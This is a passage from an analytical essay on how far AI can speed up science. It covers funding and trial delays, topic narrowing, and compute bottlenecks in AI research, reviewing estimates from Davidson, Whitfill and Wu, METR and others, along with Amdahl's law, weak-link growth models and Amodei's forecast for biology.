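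Slow funding is harder to get round. According to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if the application succeeds. That wait lengthens a three-year project by a third to a half. AI can draft the application in an afternoon, but if every applicant uses it, the funder has more applications to read.

### Whether scientists are crowding into the same topics

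Institutions also influence which questions scientists ask, because researchers who need papers and grants tend to choose problems that reliably yield them. AI could strengthen this tendency by making some problems much easier than others.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers, and AI papers clustered where data were plentiful.

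This result compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and even if they all covered the same few topics, the rest could have been as varied as ever. Most of the AI papers also used older methods that need large datasets, such as programs trained to classify images. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar field could instead widen the range of topics scientists study.

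In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above what the earlier trend implied, and papers spread more evenly over topics. Scientists who used AI heavily for writing explored most, but they had already done so before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the reason.

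Bekkerman and colleagues found no narrowing in physics or mathematics. Computer science had been narrowing since well before 2022, as researchers moved into deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because more journals now require stock phrases about licences and authors' contributions. Most of the effect went away once the team filtered out 105 of these phrases.

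Language models have not visibly narrowed science so far. Methods that need a lot of data are more worrying, which is why Channing and Ghosh's complaint matters. If nobody gets credit for collecting data in a neglected area, AI will be of little use there, and researchers will keep working where data already exist.

Funders may add to the pressure. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes a January 2026 preprint which found that NIH and NSF grant proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to work the agencies had recently funded. At the NIH, these proposals were also more likely to be funded, and they later led to more papers but not to more breakthroughs. One would expect this if applicants use AI to imitate past winners.

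### Where a drug's twelve years go

Drug development is the clearest example of how institutions can delay a result after the science looks promising. Times vary so much between diseases that an invented case is clearer than an average. Suppose a drug for a chronic illness takes twelve years from the start of laboratory work to approval. The table divides those 144 months by what the developers are waiting for.

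| Stage | Biology | Recruiting patients | Ethics, contracts and funding | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 42 | – | 5 | 1 |
| Phase 1: safety in a few dozen people | 6 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit in a few hundred | 12 | 9 | 6 | – |
| Phase 3: benefit and safety in thousands | 18 | 18 | 9 | – |
| Approval | – | – | – | 12 |
| Total months | 78 | 30 | 23 | 13 |

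The months spent on regulatory review are the most predictable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object to a first trial in people, and aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about a year after the company applies. The figures in the other columns are only plausible guesses, but *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that recruiting participants takes years and that ethics approvals, data agreements and contracts between universities take many months.

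Paperwork and review together take 36 months, a quarter of the total. Recruitment takes another 30, but only part of that delay is institutional. A trial may fill slowly because the disease is rare, or because few hospitals take part and each one requires its own contract. Institutions therefore account for between a quarter and nearly half of the delay.

Cutting every biological step by a tenth would save about eight months, compared with six to seven for the same cut to every institutional step, including recruitment. Biology is therefore still a slightly tighter limit for this drug. However, a government can speed up a contract but not the course of a chronic illness.

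AI has mainly shortened the laboratory and animal work in the first row. Channing and Ghosh report that Insilico Medicine developed ISM001-055, a drug designed by AI, in under 18 months. If AI cut this work from 42 months to 18, the hypothetical drug would arrive after ten years instead of twelve. Halving the time spent on paperwork, review and recruitment would save 33 months instead of 24.

Speeding up drug development doesn't by itself produce more drugs. If a process that takes twelve years yields 50 drugs a year, shortening it to ten would bring each drug out two years sooner, but after a brief surge the output would return to 50 a year. Lasting growth in that number requires that the money saved pay for more trials or that fewer candidates fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so AI may do more good by picking better candidates than by finding them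 faster.

### What faster approval has cost

Some reforms have saved time without much loss. In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let it hire more reviewers, and the usual time has fallen to about a year. Having more people do the same checks should reduce safety very little, although a deadline may push reviewers to decide before they are satisfied.

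Another reform from 1992, accelerated approval, saves years by accepting weaker evidence. For serious diseases, the FDA can approve a drug if it changes an early sign, such as the size of a tumour, that should predict real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won approval this way in 2011. It did not work in the confirming trial, whose results came out in 2019. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, after doctors had been able to prescribe a probably ineffective drug for twelve years.

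Britain's RECOVERY trial saved time by recruiting in more than 170 hospitals and keeping its forms short. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020, nine days after its designers drafted the plan, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial collected less detail on side effects, and doctors knew who was getting the drug, but neither matters much for measuring survival. The method suits common diseases with quick outcomes and would help less with an illness that takes ten years to develop.

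Fast trials can miss rare side effects, as the COVID-19 vaccines show. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to about 22,000 people in the main trial. A side effect must affect at least about one person in 7,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in a group that size. Doctors discovered rarer side effects, such as heart inflammation in some young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The risk of missing them was clearly worth taking during a deadly pandemic, but it might not be for a mild condition with good treatments.

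These cases support the counterargument that institutions can adapt when the gains are large enough. AI companies have also begun to redesign the research process around AI. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Much of the speed comes from having animal-testing plans approved in advance and veterinarians on standby.

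Institutions tend to adapt more slowly without an emergency. Companies spent heavily on computers in the 1980s, but economists saw little gain in productivity until the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work and retrained their staff. If science follows the same course, AI's benefits could arrive a decade after the tools do.

Some of the delay is also worth keeping. Roughly two in five drugs that reach phase 3 fail there, so a country that skipped phase 3 would get useful drugs years earlier, along with many that are useless or harmful. AI tools need similar testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a program from Epic, a medical records company, that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers checked it in hospitals, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

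Kapoor and colleagues discuss the obstacles to testing drugs by computer simulation, which could in principle save both biological and institutional time. One obstacle is that a regulator would first have to know how often the simulations are right. This requires comparing their predictions with the results of many ordinary trials, including trials of drugs that the simulations wrongly predicted would work.

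## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI developers need chips to test a new training method, but they don't need patients, animals or a regulator. Once AI systems can do much of a researcher's work, a lab can add the equivalent of thousands of researchers within months, while its supply of chips for experiments grows much more slowly. It is disputed how much the extra researchers would achieve under those conditions.

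If research labour and experimental compute are complements, the AI researchers will soon have more ideas than the lab has chips to test, and chip supply will again limit how fast research progresses. If they are substitutes, careful reasoning can replace many experiments. AI could then improve faster and faster on existing hardware, a process known as a software intelligence explosion.

The dispute is about the growth of AI capability, but it has some bearing on other sciences, because a biologist might also hope to replace experiments with reasoning. The idea is easiest to test in AI research, where researchers' labor and compute both have market prices and the experiments run on computers.

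### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, by Tom Davidson, applies the constant-elasticity formula to AI research, with the speed at which algorithms improve as the output and experimental compute held fixed. If compute and AI labour have equal weights and r is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about thirtyfold.

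Approaching the ceiling would take an enormous amount of labour. The table shows how many times faster progress in algorithms would be on the same chips.

| AI labour compared with today | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

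The r = −0.4 column is close to Epoch AI's view in a post that Davidson quotes. Epoch found no good estimate for AI research, so it used an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that if AI research is similar, a software-driven acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They cover short periods and narrow ranges, and they show what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become much smarter. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

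Davidson also argues that labs need experiments rather than compute itself, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't let labs run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments labs can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This answer is good but not decisive, since labs also hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

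There may also be several routes to better AI, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, end unpromising experiments early, or improve the data instead. Finally, Davidson argues that a ceiling below ten is implausible given how much abundant labour could do. This argument rests mostly on intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling.

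Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. Such an explosion would increase effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Davidson expects compute bottlenecks to matter little in the early stages. The table suggests that these stages would be short, because with a thousand times today's labour, progress at r = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at r = 0.

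### Two estimates that contradict each other

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each lab and year, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, research compute and the price of compute.

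The price of compute fell sharply relative to pay over this period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. This elasticity of substitution (2.58) implies that scarce compute does not put a ceiling on what more researchers can achieve.

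Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute needed to train the lab's largest models. Suppose both of these quantities grow tenfold while the lab's staff triples. Compute per employee more than triples, but near-frontier experiments per employee fall by two-thirds. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and labs had fewer experiments per person. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

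The contradiction persists in most of the alternative versions.

| Version | Elasticity using compute | Elasticity using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below one, which makes compute and labour weak complements. With equal weights, that estimate would put the ceiling at about 325. Its margin of error includes one, so this version can't show whether there is a ceiling.

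The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. An error in this ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed, but it could then badly distort the results. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the near-zero estimate depends entirely on how labs changed their hiring.

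The estimate of 2.58 uses better data, but it relies on raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should have made little difference, but it reversed the result. The study therefore gives some reason to think that model size matters, but it doesn't show how strong the bottleneck is.

### Algorithms that need more compute

Even if AI researchers needed few experiments, their discoveries might work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence for this from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how quickly algorithms improved the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly 100-fold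 for frontier models and less than 8-fold for small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If both start at one, capability is one, and a hundredfold improvement in algorithms alone leaves it there because compute is still one. If compute also grows tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold. In this case, a lab with many AI researchers could make great discoveries but not benefit from them until it had more chips.

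Algorithmic progress may depend less on growing compute than its history suggests. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that improve small models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look harder for such algorithms and find more of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore provides good evidence that past progress relied on growing compute, but weaker evidence that future progress must.

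Some theoretical work on intelligence explosions doesn't account for these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute. Its conditions for an explosion therefore apply only if compute isn't a bottleneck.

### When progress would sustain itself

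The model by Cunningham and colleagues does not require choosing a value for r. It describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If the loop is strong enough to overcome this, progress speeds up even without more chips or staff, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

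The condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed one:

- The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets this number at one.
- The response of capability to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
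- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises effective research effort. Nobody has measured this well.

If one point raises research effort by 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by about 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency would therefore produce the extra 1% of effort needed to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. If one point raised effort by more than 15%, progress would accelerate by itself.

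To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

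The true figure was probably lower than 9%, because the engineers may have overestimated their gains and because labour is only part of research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4.4% per point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, which is below the 9% estimate but still above 4.4%. Research effort, however, may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

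The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. The loop could therefore cross the threshold soon, but it might not stay above it. If experimental compute is a strong complement to AI labour, each further gain in capability will add less to research effort. Some improvements also have natural limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its potential speed, even perfect code can only double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches the next bottleneck.

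### What happened inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August AI agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans.

If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a person's, OpenAI's research labour would have risen to 4.1 times its human workforce. The formula predicts that, with compute fixed, algorithms would then improve 2.0 times as fast if r = 0, 1.9 times as fast if r = −0.2 and 1.8 times as fast if r = −0.4. Nobody could distinguish these predictions with current data, so we can't yet infer from heavy use of agents which value of r is right.

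An hour of an agent's work is also worth less than an hour of a person's for many tasks. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue.

Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

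In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allotted to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, but the evidence is weak because a company that has already paid for chips will usually find some use for them.

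AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab that adds more of them has fewer chips left for their experiments. The heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation each used more than $7,000 of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At March 2026 rental prices, $7,000 would pay for about 124 H100 chips running all day. The actual number of chips used is probably smaller, since customer prices include a profit margin.

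### Why Anthropic sped up

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its progress. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

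*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to the dispute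 over compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If each had contributed half of past progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

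Cotra then assumes that r is zero and that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in speed, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The range of four to nine would be different if compute and labour were complements.

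| r | Labour needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| −1 | Impossible | Impossible |

If AI labour alone made Anthropic's algorithms improve more than twice as fast, r must be above −1, at least with equal weights, which would rule out the most severe kind of bottleneck. Epoch's value of −0.4 would still be possible, because the ceiling it implies is well above Anthropic's speedup.

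Extra compute for experiments may account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the likely growth in research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

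METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the question, because labs can use more chips for experiments even if the number used to train released models grows no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's progress depended on getting more chips, and it could slow once there are few chips left for the leading labs to outbid other users for.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. But METR also tested work that requires judgement, where models remain weaker than they are at coding. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*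 (2026). This weakness matters for the substitution argument because Davidson's alternatives to brute-force experiments, such as designing better ones, depend on good judgement. More agents that write code quickly would mostly increase the demand for experiments.

### An experiment that could decide it

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No public data exist on the share spent on running AI researchers. Yearly figures for experimental compute would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study and let readers check whether Tadepalli is right about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly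 report how they allocate compute. These reports could help if their categories separate experiments from final training.

Even with better records, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI labour from that of chips, because labs tend to add both at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Since this is expensive, they also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour, and surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

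The survey would probably be of little use, because doubling labour speeds up progress by almost the same amount whether r is −0.2 or zero, and no manager can estimate the speedup accurately enough to tell the two apart. An experiment could detect the larger differences at a hundred times the labour, where progress would be 10 times as fast if r is zero, 6 times as fast at −0.2 and 3.9 times as fast at Epoch's −0.4.

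A lab could test whether more researchers make up for scarce compute by setting each team's budget for AI agents at random, keeping its chips for experiments fixed, and comparing how much the teams improved training efficiency after several months. AI makes this experiment feasible, since no lab could hire a hundred times as many people for some of its teams. OpenAI's heaviest users already spend about twelve times as much on agents as its median researcher, but comparing them would be less informative because they may differ in many other ways. The agents would have to run on separate chips, and the lab would need to limit how much teams copied from each other. It should also repeat the comparison later, because teams may need time to learn how to use so much labour.

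## Whether one slow stage holds back all of research

Most sciences, unlike AI research, depend partly on cells, patients or instruments that more chips can't speed up. How much AI can do for these sciences depends on how much the slow stages limit progress, and on whether AI can make those stages less limiting.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate of the ceiling comes from Amdahl's law in computing. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program can save at most the time that part used to take. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times as fast. If that share becomes instantaneous, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

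Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 60 are desk work and 40 are laboratory work. If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. If AI does it instantly, the project takes 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as before. Speeding up the desk work more than tenfold therefore saves at most six more days.

Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, applies the law to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. Duraisamy guesses that AI could take over about 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, so even perfect AI would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and set up factories. Duraisamy accepts that the 30% figure could change once AI becomes capable enough.

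Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a laboratory can finish. Suppose the 40 laboratory days all use one instrument, which is available 300 days a year. A scientist working alone could finish three projects a year without AI and 7.5 with instant desk work. Two scientists sharing the instrument would go from six projects to 7.5. Three scientists would finish no more projects than before, because they already keep the instrument busy all year. The law can therefore greatly overstate the gain from faster desk work in a crowded laboratory.

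It can also understate what AI achieves, because it assumes that the laboratory work stays the same. Suppose the 40 days consist of four experiments of ten days each, and only the last one works. If AI designs better experiments, the scientist may need fewer of them.

| Experiments needed | Laboratory days | Speedup if desk work still takes 60 days | Speedup if desk work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
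| 4 | 40 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 10 |

Avoiding the three failures makes the project only 1.4 times as fast if the desk work is still slow, but four times as fast if the desk work is already instant. Good experimental design therefore speeds up a project more when the rest of the work is fast. The remaining experiment still takes ten days, so a speedup of more than tenfold would require a quicker kind of experiment.

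### When the stages multiply

A March 2026 paper by three economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, treats research as four stages whose productivities multiply. (It shares the title *AI in Science* with the study by Codreanu and colleagues.) The number of new ideas equals the existing stock of ideas times the number of scientists times their productivity, and productivity is the product of four terms:

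productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The first term is the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period. The second is how good the team is at combining existing ideas to find one that might answer the question. The third is the chance that a design the team tests will work, and the fourth is the number of tests a scientist can do in a given time. In the paper's main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a faulty protein. The idea picks out a family of molecules, the design is one molecule from that family, and the test shows whether it binds.

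In a product, doubling any one term doubles the result. If the number of tests could grow without limit, so could the number of discoveries, even if the team never got better at asking questions. Amdahl's law instead adds up the time each stage takes, so the slow stages would take just as long even if the fast ones took no time.

But three of the four stages involve chances, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding a question each month, a 20% chance of finding a usable idea for it, and a 10% chance that any given test succeeds. If it runs four tests a month, it averages 0.04 successes a month, or about one every two years. Perfect AI could raise all three chances to 100%, which would make the team 100 times as productive (2 × 5 × 10). Every test would then succeed, so only more tests could raise output further.

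The multiplicative model therefore has a limit too, although in this example it is 100 times the starting point instead of 2.5 times. The limit depends on how often researchers fail now. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so perfect selection could raise approvals per drug tested at most tenfold.

An older economic model, the O-ring theory Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, uses similar arithmetic. It was inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, one bad part can ruin the whole product, however good the other parts are. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares this to a car in which some parts could survive 300 miles an hour but others limit it to a much lower speed.

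Each model describes part of research. The four-stage model suits AI that helps scientists choose better questions and designs, because the chances of success at each stage multiply. Amdahl's law suits AI that writes code or drafts papers faster, because the time spent on each stage adds up. Protein design has gained mostly through higher hit rates, which fits the four-stage model. But most scientists use AI mainly for desk work, which is closer to what Amdahl's law describes, and many report that their main bottleneck has moved to later stages.

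The multiplicative model also implies that no stage is the binding constraint, because the same percentage improvement in any stage raises output equally. That is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that has a surplus of ideas and a long queue for one instrument. Agrawal and colleagues themselves warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold down total output, and they expect human judgement to remain essential for about ten years. Their own evidence casts doubt on that expectation. On a set of abstract puzzles meant to require such judgement, the best AI systems improved from low single digits to 54% within about a year, compared with 60% for the average person.

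### Weak links in the whole economy

Growth economists have studied the same problem for entire economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as a person could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test.

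Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the effect of such weak links. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. A lower elasticity gives a smaller gain. As σ approaches one, the gain becomes infinite, because no task is essential any more.

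| What machines do infinitely well | Share of the economy | σ | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2% |
| All cognitive labour | One-third | 0.3 | 19% |
| All cognitive labour | One-third | 0.5 | 50% |
| All cognitive labour | One-third | 0.75 | 238% |
| All cognitive labour | Half | 0.2 | 19% |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the 50% result to Jones. According to Conversable Economist, Jones later published a gain of 19% for an example in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. That figure implies an elasticity of about 0.2. The result therefore depends at least as much on the elasticity as on how much work AI can do.

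The formula holds everything else fixed, so it assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing useful afterwards. If all the resources freed from cognitive work went into the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes years, so the lower figure is a better guide to the short run. But a scientist who spends less time writing code can often move to laboratory work right away, if an instrument is free.

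Jones and Tonetti also simulate how quickly automation might spread. In an early 2026 version, they found that output would be 4% above its previous trend in 2040, after 20 simulated years, and 19% above it in 2060. They have since revised the figures, most recently in Jones's slides from May.

| Simulation | Output above trend, 2040 | Output above trend, 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past automation, first version | 4% | 19% |
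| The same, March 2026 | 3% | 13% |
| The same, May 2026 | 4% | 15% |
| All machines improve as fast as computers, March 2026 | 140% | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The first three rows assume that AI resembles earlier automation. Firms keep switching tasks from people to machines at roughly the historical pace, and people get only 0.5% better each year at the tasks they still do. With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. Most of the gain comes when the last few weak links disappear, so growth speeds up very slowly at first and can then explode.

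The historical evidence for weak links is fairly good, but one measurement is shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks since 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. However, they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the task level, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

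These results are about GDP and are a poor guide to how fast science could go. Research is a small part of the economy, so it could become several times as productive before GDP changed much. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of living longer, which may be the main reward of medical research. The model includes research, but it assumes that machines take over research tasks and ordinary production tasks together. If AI can automate the work of a theoretical chemist long before that of a kindergarten teacher, as seems likely, new ideas would come sooner than in the simulation.

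Jones also considers faster paths possible. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

### Amodei's case for faster biology

The best-known argument that science could speed up much more comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed and directing experiments through robots or human assistants. He predicts that this would compress 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years.

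Amodei agrees that intelligence has limits, and lists five things that restrict what it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed, which limits experiments on cells and animals.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
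- Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what people will allow, for example in clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Economists measure the marginal returns to labour or capital, which are how much a little more of either would add to output. Amodei proposes measuring the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way. He expects the five factors to limit intelligence severely in the short run. Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways round most of them, and he treats only the physical laws as absolute. For example, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, design better instruments, or help to reform clinical trials.

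Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Small groups of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests that talent matters more than the number of experiments. Some discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI systems could work on different ones at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

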